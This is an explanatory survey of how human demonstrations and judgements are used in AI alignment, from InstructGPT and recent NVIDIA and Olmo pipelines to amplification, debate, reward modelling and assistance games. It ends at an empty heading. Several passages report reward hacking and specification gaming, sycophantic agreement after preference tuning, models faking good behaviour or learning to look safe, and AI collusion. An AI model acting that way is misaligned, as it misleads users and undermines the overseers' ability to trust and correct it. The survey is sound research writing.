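# Human judgements and demonstrations as training data for AI alignment

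## How people's judgements and demonstrations enter AI training

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people want. *Position* (2024), a paper on how people and AI systems adapt to each other, traces the problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who hand a job to a machine they cannot effectively interrupt should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. AI systems now write, program and act on people's behalf, often faster than anyone can follow. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that human judgements are critical at every stage of alignment, from choosing the training data to overseeing the finished system in use.

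Instead of relying on human judgements and demonstrations, a designer could define an objective function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and train the system to raise its score. This works for chess because the rules determine who won. But nobody has such a formula for most of what people want from an AI system, and approximations can go wrong. Suppose a designer wants good summaries and rewards short texts that share many words with the original. A model can then score highly by copying a few sentences full of keywords, even if they miss the main point. Researchers call this specification gaming. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) counts it among the results of a gap between the objective a system optimises and the goal people have in mind.

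People who cannot define a good summary can usually still write one, or at least tell which of two is better. Training on human data relies on this ability, using either demonstrations or judgements. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, and the model learns either to imitate it or to infer the person's goal from it. A judgement is a person's rating of a model output or their choice between several outputs. A choice between two outputs is called a comparison.

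The policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule for choosing an output or action in each situation. A reward model is a second model that learns from people's judgements to score any output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to score well on the reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes RLHF as a state-of-the-art response to badly specified rewards, but warns that it may reinforce policies that exploit people's biases and blind spots.

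### One request through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually full account of the whole sequence. It describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions. One of the sample requests is for a short story about a bear who visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home.

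Before it receives such a request, the model goes through pretraining. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of internet text. People wrote that text, but mostly not as answers to requests. At this stage, a model might respond to the bear request with a story, or it might equally continue with more writing exercises, because a sentence like that often appears in a list of them. Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting what comes next on a web page is a different task from following an instruction helpfully and safely.

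Next, a contractor writes the bear story, which serves as the demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning takes the model through thousands of pairs of requests and answers, raising the probability it assigns to the words people wrote. After one pass through the data, the model was already overfitting, meaning that its predictions of demonstrations it had not seen were getting worse. Further passes still improved how people rated its answers, which suggests that matching what people write is not quite the same target as producing what they prefer. The team trained for 16 passes.

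A demonstration also doesn't show how a slightly worse story would differ from a good one, so the team collected comparisons. The model wrote several bear stories, and a labeller ranked four to nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons learned to give any answer to a request a single score, which was higher for answers that labellers would probably prefer.

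In the last stage, the policy writes a new bear story, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring stories more likely. No person reads these stories during training. A penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model it started from, because a policy optimized too strongly for the score can produce answers that score well without being good. The team could then collect comparisons of the improved policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train the policy again, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only had supervised training.

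About 40 contractors supplied the answers and the rankings. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the models, and the contractors wrote the rest.

| Dataset | Training prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 | a written answer |
| Comparisons | 33,000 | a ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | nothing (the reward model scored the answers) |

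Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, though both have 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should stick to a given text, InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Fine-tuning on demonstrations accounted for part of the gain in labellers' preferences, and reinforcement learning on the comparisons added to it.

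Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to public collections favouring tasks that a program can grade, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison may have favoured InstructGPT, because it had trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Still, much of what people wanted in 2022 could not be graded by a formula or any other automatic test.

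InstructGPT's developers acknowledge that the model learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. The contractors had to guess what a customer meant from the prompt alone, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

### Three roles of human data

Human data are used in three ways. When a contractor writes the bear story, the policy is trained directly on its words. Comparisons can also train the policy directly, in methods that don't use a reward model, but InstructGPT used them to train a reward model. People labelled a limited set of answers, a model learned from those labels, and that model then supplied the training signal for every later answer. Human data were also used for the final evaluation. OpenAI's main measure of success was a new round of human ratings, on prompts from customers who were absent from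 the training data. In this round, contractors prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers described as what they really cared about, whereas they had put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data.

The effect of a mistake depends on the person's role. If one contractor writes a dull story, the policy learns to imitate one dull story among some 13,000 answers. If contractors as a group overrate long stories, the reward model learns that bias and applies it to every story it scores. The policy is trained to get high scores, so it drifts towards longer stories. A mistake in the final check doesn't affect training, but it can allow a faulty model to be released.

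### What people still supply

In the openly documented models of 2025 and 2026, other models provide most of the direct training signal. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a small open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes supervised fine-tuning on more than 18 million samples. Language models wrote most of the answers, and in many of the longer conversations a language model also played the user. People contributed mainly through the prompts and source material, such as real conversations with chatbots, competition problems and bug reports from software projects. Reinforcement learning then used about 350,000 tasks, most of them with a verifiable reward, meaning that an automatic test such as running the code decides the score.

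Human judgements return at the RLHF stage, where NVIDIA used them to train a large language model that then judged pairs of answers without people. The training data were HelpSteer3 (a public set of human preference labels), votes from a website where visitors compare chatbots, and some synthetic safety examples. The judge reasons in writing about both answers, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. In training, it was rewarded for coming close to the labels. Each RLHF step used 128 prompts with 16 answers each. The judge compared each answer with the next, and the last with the first, for a total of 2,048 judgements per step.

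*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a related family of reasoning models, describes a reward model for which people supplied a little under half of the training data. Its developers started with 50,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3 and the older HelpSteer2, and dropped the pairs that annotators had found about equal, which left 36,000. They then added model-generated pairs to bring the total to 82,000. At the pace of Nemotron 3 Nano, RLHF uses 36,000 machine judgements in about 18 steps.

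*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, presents preference tuning as a way to raise the model's capability, where earlier work had used it mainly to match human preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the data. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer was always the one from a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected answer came from one with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 longer conversations were also synthetic. So what a model report calls "preference data" may contain no preferences that people expressed. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, preference tuning more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement, which is the habit of going along with whatever a user claims.

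Price is one reason for the shift. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found in *Human or Synthetic?* that human preference data matched synthetic data on helpfulness only when its budget was roughly a hundred times larger.

The newest pipelines still use human judgement. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations, had another company's model write several answers to each, and used a reward model to pick the best. The specialist chat model in the same project went through several rounds of RLHF. NVIDIA's engineers noticed that more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one, so they built a larger reward model. This helps only to the extent that the reward model's training labels are sound. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026), the report on a model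 from October, still lists RLHF alongside training on automatic tests.

Anthropic's system card for the closed model Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July 2026, has a paragraph on crowd workers that gives no quantities. The workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), so people both supply training data and check the result. Models are also taking over at least part of the final check. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is the judge on one of the main chat benchmarks for Nemotron 3 Nano.

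In the models with published counts, people now supply a very small part of the training signal by volume, but their influence is probably greater than their share. Where no automatic test exists, as with the bear story, the judge models in NVIDIA's pipelines learned what to reward largely from human labels, so a flaw in those labels can still reach the policy through those models.

### Five weaknesses of human supervision

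Voudouris and colleagues argue that researchers have studied the cognitive and social side of these judgements remarkably little, given how much depends on them. They name five bottlenecks.

- People's judgements are biased and shift with context: an irrelevant extra option can change which of two answers someone prefers, an effect that Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, list among the distortions in human feedback.
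- People hold different and conflicting values, so there is no single set of preferences for a model to learn.
- People have limited attention and work slowly, while AI systems produce more and more behaviour to monitor.
- People find it hard to work out what would have happened if a system had acted differently.
- People cannot reliably verify work that lies beyond their own expertise, like the judges in AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

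## Which alignment proposals need human data, and at which step

InstructGPT's developers used demonstrations first, then comparisons, then a final round of ratings. Researchers have proposed many other arrangements, mostly for future systems whose work nobody could check without help. The proposals differ a good deal in what people must supply and when.

Evan Hubinger asks four questions about each proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Would people like a model that pursued the training objective (outer alignment)? Would training produce a model that pursues that objective, rather than another that happened to fit (inner alignment)? Would the training be practical for a careful developer? Would the finished system be good enough for people to use?

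Eight of the eleven proposals train a model on people's decisions or ratings. Five are versions of amplification, in which a person works with copies of the model, two are versions of reward modelling, and one is debate. The other three, STEM AI, microscope AI and reinforcement learning in a specially designed environment, could do without such data. But all eleven include some inspection with transparency tools, which show what a network is doing internally, and somebody has to decide what counts as a bad sign.

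### Amplification

Amplification is for questions that a person could not answer alone but could answer with help from the model being trained. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a person who answers questions with access to a model M. In imitative amplification, M learns to give on its own the answers that Amp(M) gives. The improved M then helps the person with harder questions, which produces better answers for M to copy, and the process repeats. The human data are demonstrations of how a person splits up a question and combines the answers to its parts.

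Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, run four processes side by side:

1. A person receives a question, writes a subquestion, reads the model's answer to it and writes the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person answers the original question. The system stores the whole transcript.
2. A second model, the human predictor, learns from these transcripts to write the person's subquestions and final answers.
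3. The human predictor takes the person's place and works through many more questions with the main model's help.
4. The main model learns from the resulting pairs of questions and answers to answer in one go.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday, and the same question works for amplification. In this example, it is February and the user is still waiting for a passport. The person answering the question first asks the model which places are warm at this time of year, and the model answers Bali and Hawaii. The person then asks whether the passport could arrive in time for Bali, and the model answers that the express service takes two weeks. The person writes "Bali" as the final answer. The system records all three human decisions (the two subquestions and the final answer), and the human predictor learns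 to produce them. The main model trains on runs in which the predictor takes the person's place, and learns to go straight from the holiday question to "Bali".

Nobody marks the model's subanswers right or wrong. If the model had wrongly answered that getting a passport takes two months, the person would probably have written "Hawaii", and the error would have entered the training data as a human answer.

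Without a person at the start, training would produce nothing useful, because the main model begins by answering at random and no outside score separates good answers from bad ones. Christiano and colleagues explain that the only standard is how the person chooses to combine the subanswers. Training can start only because the person can answer some easy questions without help. Later, the human predictor, a model that learns to respond as the person would, replaces the person for most questions. People still have to supply new transcripts, because the main model's subanswers change as it improves and the predictor has to learn how a person would respond to the new ones.

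Proponents of amplification hope that learning to split up a question is much easier than learning to answer it. In five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm took the person's place in all five tasks, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions.

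With unlimited training, imitative amplification would approach what its proponents call HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a huge tree of people who consult other people, who consult others in turn. The argument for its safety is that humans make every decision in the tree. Hubinger notes that this also limits the tree, because if some problems need a flash of insight that nobody can break into subtasks, it won't solve them.

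The inspection can use human judgement in two ways. In intermittent oversight, a person helped by an earlier copy of the model examines the current one from time to time and can stop the training. In relaxed adversarial training, the same assisted person estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training pushes that estimate down, so the person's judgement becomes training data. Training on the estimate might steer the model away from deception before it starts, but it might also teach the model to look safe to that person.

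Approval-based amplification trains the model on a person's judgement of its answer, instead of training it to copy the person's answer. The model proposes "Bali", the person asks a copy of the model about passports and then scores the proposal, and training raises the expected score. The person never has to write an answer. People can often recognise a good idea that they could not have had, so the method could go beyond HCH. However, it also rewards convincing nonsense if the person approves of it. Hubinger mentions a variant in which the score measures how close the model's answer is to the one the person would have given before seeing it. In the limit, that variant leads back to HCH. A rating can therefore carry the same information as a demonstration, depending on what the person compares the answer with.

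Two of the eleven proposals combine imitation with reward from an environment. In one, the model earns reward when a person using its answers does well in the environment, and developers can shift the weight between reward and imitation during training. The end point is HCH if the reward fades to nothing, or whatever behaviour does best in that environment if the imitation does. In the other, developers train a separate agent by reinforcement learning, and the question-answering model learns to give a person the information they need to predict what that agent will do. The developers then discard the agent and keep the question-answering model.

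### Recursive reward modelling

Reward modelling, of which InstructGPT's use of human comparisons is one example, becomes difficult when people can't judge the outcome. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes using the same method to train agents that help people judge. In step 1, people train an agent A₁ on a task they can judge. In each later step k, the agent Aₖ₋₁ helps them judge the work of Aₖ.

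Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading whole novels would take far too long, so people first train assistants for narrower jobs, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar or describing how the characters develop. People judge the assistants' summaries and reports, and those judgements train the assistants' reward models. People then use the assistants' reports to judge the novels, and those judgements train the novel-writing agent's reward model. Human data are therefore used at every level, and a flaw at one level can affect the next. Leike and colleagues consider it an important open question whether such errors grow or shrink from level to level.

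The person also has to divide the evaluation into parts that together cover all of it. If no assistant reports on the dialogue, for example, the novelist's dialogue goes unchecked. As more levels are added, the person does less of the evaluation, and in less detail, and more depends on whether each assistant deserves people's trust.

This method needs judgements but no demonstrations, which Hubinger counts as an advantage because judgements may be more reliable and easier to get. Both proposals assume that evaluating is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, but they think it holds if the answer must also come with an explanation.

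If people stop providing data partway through training, the reward model stops changing. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its game score collapsed. If people had kept judging its behaviour, they could have corrected the loopholes as the agent found them.

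### Debate

Debate needs less human input than amplification does, at least per question. Two copies of a model, usually called Alice and Bob, each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's.

On the holiday question, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped there might choose Bali because it is warm. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Alice has no further argument that would change the judge's mind, so the judge names Bob the winner. That verdict is the only human data training needs from the debate, whereas amplification recorded three decisions. The judge may have changed sides twice along the way, but this doesn't affect the reward. Irving and colleagues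 suggest also asking for the judge's opinion between statements, to check that debates settle down.

People also supply the instructions for judging debates, such as that the winner is the debater who told the judge the most useful true thing. Training takes far more debates than people could watch, so a reward model learns to predict human verdicts and judges most of the debates. The reward model can be weaker than the debaters if judging is easier than debating. After training, the system needs no judge, because the user takes its opening answer.

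Irving and colleagues use an analogy from the theory of computation to explain how one verdict could settle a question that the judge doesn't understand. Suppose the judge is a simple program, and the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice states a total, along with the totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob points again. After about as many rounds as the enormous number has binary digits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge then tests.

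A judge who can only check a proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters never miss an argument and the judge never errs. With a human judge, debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

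Later versions of debate still end with a human judgement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules of the game between the models, but the reward for both debaters still comes from a human judgement after the last statement. Rules can replace the judge in the board game Go, where the players' moves answer each other and the rules decide who won, so the debate becomes ordinary self-play. No such rules exist for a question about holidays, so the debaters would have no score without a judge.

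### Value learning

Value learning treats a person's goal as unknown and their behaviour as evidence about it. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a reward function that explains a record of someone's actions, though several usually fit.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that someone teaching a task should act differently from someone who only wants to get it done. A person who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is. They therefore define a game in which a human and a robot both act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. This reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior, a guess about how likely each value of θ is, and updates it after every human action.

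In their example, θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the person prefers paperclips to staples. A set of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. If the person chooses as they would when working alone, they make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot can then tell only that θ is above 0.5, so its average estimate of θ becomes 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead made one of each, and the robot took this as a sign of near-indifference, it would make 50 of each, worth 50, and the person would give up 0.02 on their own items but gain 4.1 on the robot's.

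The human data here are actions the person chooses partly for their effect on the robot. Without them, the robot has only its prior, so it makes 50 of each whatever the person wants.

For years researchers tried assistance games only in very small environments. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The user sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant does not. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an experienced player assisting in half of them. They trained a model to imitate these people, combined it with a planning algorithm, and used the combination to simulate the user while training the assistant. The reward came from a program that compared the building with the blueprint.

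Other user models were trained without human data. The one trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm finished 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people and 26% for the model that combined imitation with planning. An assistant trained with such a model learns to help a user who builds much faster than real people do.

With real users, the finished assistant scored 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. Both AI assistants drew on the same recorded sessions, so the gap comes from how training used the recordings and from the reward, which the imitator never received. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version in which one language model plays the user and another judges whether the task is done. People would then supply little beyond task descriptions and perhaps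 some real conversations, and the judge model's criterion for a finished task would replace theirs.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning algorithms that achieve close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint policy in hindsight. It also shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief about computation is false. But the paper prescribes an algorithm for the human as well as the assistant, and real users may not follow theirs.

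### Proposals that need few human labels or none

STEM AI would learn only from problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its training data would leave out people, because a model that knows nothing about human psychology should be worse at deceiving them. Developers would still use human judgement to choose the problems, to check that the model isn't representing anything outside its subject, and to decide what to do with the results. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are trained with automatic tests on some similar problems, but they had already learned from human text, so they don't have this protection. A drawback, according to Hubinger, is that a STEM AI couldn't help to align other systems, since that requires thinking about people.

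In microscope AI, developers train a model to predict some body of data, then use transparency tools to find out what it has learned. People read the findings and make the decisions themselves. Training needs no human ratings, but the finished predictor is of little use until somebody studies it. This approach could work for a few large decisions, such as the direction of a research programme, but not for the many small ones where paying a person costs too much.

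The first proposal in Hubinger's overview puts many agents into an environment where honesty and cooperation are advantageous, to imitate the conditions in which people evolved to cooperate. It uses no human ratings, but the designers rely on their own judgement to set the environment's rules. The agents might learn to cooperate with one another but not with people, or to follow instructions only while doing so gains them resources.

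Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that uses human text without imitating it. Their Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories that would explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses these theories to estimate how probable an answer is. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns to produce such sentences. The Scientist AI would record that someone wrote the sentence, and treat its truth as one possible reason they wrote it, among others such as what they were trying to achieve. A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), develops this by labelling claims with their context, so that the predictor doesn't treat a claim as fact because it is often repeated.

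The system still needs people's writing as evidence, but no one has to demonstrate good behaviour or rate answers. To guard other AI agents, it would estimate the probability that each action they propose causes harm, and block the action if that probability is above some threshold. For this, people have to say what counts as harm and how much risk they accept. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone could formally state the difference between right and wrong without listing every case, and compare the problem to writing laws without loopholes. Their short-term plan also starts from an existing frontier model, so it inherits the effects of whatever human feedback shaped that model, while their long-term plan trains from scratch.

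Formal guarantees require human judgement at the first step, when somebody writes down a property the system should have, for example that a program never changes files outside its own folder. Proving that the system has this property requires no human ratings, but the proof covers only what the person thought to write down. Leike and colleagues list formal verification among the ways to build trust in an agent, yet suspect that some human intentions cannot be stated precisely in formal terms. Developers would then have to learn the specification from data, which would again require human judgements. Dung and Mai (2026) similarly argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a definition of safety may be too narrow, so a system proved safe by that definition could still cause a catastrophe.

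Some newer methods reduce human labelling without removing it. In constitutional AI and deliberative alignment, people write principles, and a model applies them in place of most human labels. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor labels data for a more capable model, in the hope that the stronger model will do better than its labels. In representation engineering, researchers show a trained model examples of a concept such as honesty, find the matching pattern in its internal activity, and strengthen or weaken that pattern.

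| Proposal | Kind of human data | Step | Role | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Demonstrations and comparisons | Fine-tuning, reward model | Answers to copy, labels for the reward model | A model that continues text |
| Imitative amplification | Subquestions and final answers | Throughout training | Decisions to imitate | Untrained copies consulting each other |
| Approval-based amplification | Ratings by a person with AI help | Throughout training | Reward | No standard for a good answer |
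| Recursive reward modelling | Judgements at every level | Throughout training | Labels for each reward model | Frozen reward models that policies can exploit |
| Debate | One verdict per debate | After the last statement | Win or loss for both debaters | A game without a score |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The person's actions, including teaching | While person and robot interact | Evidence about the goal | The robot's prior |
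| AssistanceZero | 18 recorded building sessions | Before the assistant trains | Data for a model of the user | An unrealistic model of the user |
| Constitutional AI, deliberative alignment | Written principles | Before training | Standard for a model to apply | The model's existing habits |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Labels from a weaker supervisor | Fine-tuning | Labels for the stronger model | Abilities with no direction |
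| Representation engineering | Choice of concepts and examples | After training | Locating a concept inside the model | No pattern to adjust |
| STEM AI | Choice of problems, inspection | Before and after training | Limits on what the model learns | A problem-solver without limits or checks |
| Microscope AI | People's reading of the model | After training | Turning findings into decisions | A predictor that nobody has studied |
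| Scientist AI | Text as evidence; definition of harm, threshold | Training; use as a guard | Data to explain; rule for blocking actions | Less to learn from; no rule for blocking |
| Formal guarantee | A written specification | Before the proof | The property to prove | Nothing to prove |

### Would these methods fail together?

A developer who doesn't trust any single method can combine several. Dung and Mai, in a paper for the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), illustrate the possible benefit. If ten methods each fail independently one time in ten, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together one time in ten, which is no better than using one method.

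They check seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- Developers can't or won't pay the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system.
- AI capabilities become extreme, or jump suddenly.
- Models start early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow fine-tuning, for instance on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
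- Judging a task is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training generalises in dangerous ways.

RLHF has five of these weaknesses. It avoids the safety tax because it also makes products better, and it avoids collusion because no second AI system gives the feedback. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same five weaknesses, plus collusion. Debate also has five, but it might expose a model that fakes good behaviour. Representation engineering and amplification have two each in the summary table. Scientist AI has one, and it is unclear whether it has two others.

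These counts are rough. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they base it on argument rather than measured failure rates. Their table and text also disagree in places. The table treats amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says that models working on different subtasks may be prone to both. Counting both would give amplification four weaknesses and make it look much less independent of the other proposals.

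The closest entry on the list to flawed human data is the difficulty of judging, a weakness of RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate. All four turn a person's or a model's judgement into a training signal. Dung and Mai exempt amplification because they don't think evaluation is a relevant concept there, but this seems too generous. In the holiday example, the person had to decide whether to believe the model about passports, and a plausible wrong answer would have ended up in the training data.

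Methods can also fail together because they use the same labels. Suppose again that each of ten methods fails one time in ten, but that in 2% of all cases the cause is a flaw in labels that all ten share. Then all ten fail together at least 2% of the time, however different they are otherwise, which is far above the one-in-ten-billion figure. Such sharing already happens on a small scale. The public preference labels in HelpSteer3 were used to train both the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano and the reward model for Nemotron-Cascade. If the annotators liked confident answers too much, a debate judge trained on the same annotators' verdicts would probably like them too, and adding debate to RLHF would not catch the problem.

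Using different labellers would help with flaws peculiar to one group, but not with mistakes that nearly everyone makes. To catch those, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on people's impression of the output, such as running the code or examining the model's internal activity. The combination that Dung and Mai find most promising pairs debate, which relies on a judge's view of the arguments, with representation engineering, which relies on patterns inside the network. In their table, the two methods share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation from training. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that had debate built into its training, so nobody could yet say whether the two methods work together.

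## Learning from demonstrations

A policy can learn to imitate demonstrations, as with the contractor's bear story. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm instead infers the person's goal from the demonstrations, and a policy pursues that goal. The goal can carry over to situations the person never faced, and the policy can outperform the person. However, inferring the goal requires an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions.

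### Imitation and compounding error

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict what a person did. The data are pairs of a state s (what the person saw) and an action a (what they did next). The policy π gives each possible action a probability π(a | s), and training maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded steps. The loss is the negative of this sum, so a step where the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.5 adds −log 0.5, or 0.69, while a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) notes that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A language model therefore learns from internet text and from a contractor's answer by the same rule.

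A policy trained on demonstrations learns from the states the person reached, but in use it has to act in states that result from its own earlier actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies this problem in several tasks, including a racing game in which a human player demonstrated how to steer. A good driver stays on the road, so the data contain few examples of steering back onto it. Once the policy drifts towards the edge, its input is a view that is rare in its training data, so it makes more mistakes and drifts further.

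Suppose a task has T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy picks the wrong action at an average rate of ε over the states the person visited. The policy's expected total penalty exceeds the person's by at most εT², which is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 when ε = 0.001 and T = 100.

The 10 comes from the worst case. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows an average of 0.1 errors per run. If these all fall on the first step, then in one run out of ten the policy goes wrong immediately, never recovers and incurs the full cost of 1 on all 100 steps, which gives an expected cost of 10. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a similar informal argument for errors spread evenly over the run. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and the policy incurs the full cost on every step from then on. In the example, the expected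 cost is then about 4.9.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), has the expert label the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert does the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recording.
2. That policy does the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each state it reached.
4. A new policy trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

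If the resulting policy has an error rate of ε in the states it visits, its extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a step or so, u is about 1 and the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. But if one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u is 100 and the bound stays at 10. The expert also has to be available throughout training.

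Later theory gives better guarantees for plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the logarithmic loss above, assuming the model can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the bound on the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T, and having the expert label the learner's states cannot improve this bound without further assumptions. The growth is quadratic again if each step needs its own separately learned rule. In experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitators did not fall further behind the expert as the tasks got longer.

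People are unlikely to meet the condition that the model can represent them exactly, because they may know things that are missing from its input, or the model may be too small. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token prediction can then produce a model much further from the expert than the best one available, by a factor that grows with sequence length. They also prove that no training objective that sums a separate loss for each token can avoid this growth.

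The problem is worse for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles, which a learner never matches exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances would die out on their own. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states prevent this, and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, can too. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), worst-case error over H steps grows like (k + 1)^(H/k) for chunks of k actions. Over 20 steps, the error grows by a factor of about a million for single actions and 3,125 for chunks of four.

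For language-model agents, the expert is often a stronger model. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) has a teacher model supply the right action in each state, while the student's own actions increasingly determine which states come up. In a related method, on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and the teacher scores each token the student produces. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) found that compounding error, in which the student's mistakes may lead it to states where the teacher's scores are noise, cannot fully explain why this method fails. The paper tested this by letting the teacher take over late in the task, in the states where the two disagreed most. The teacher could still finish the task, and it did better than the student in every environment.

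### Inferring the goal

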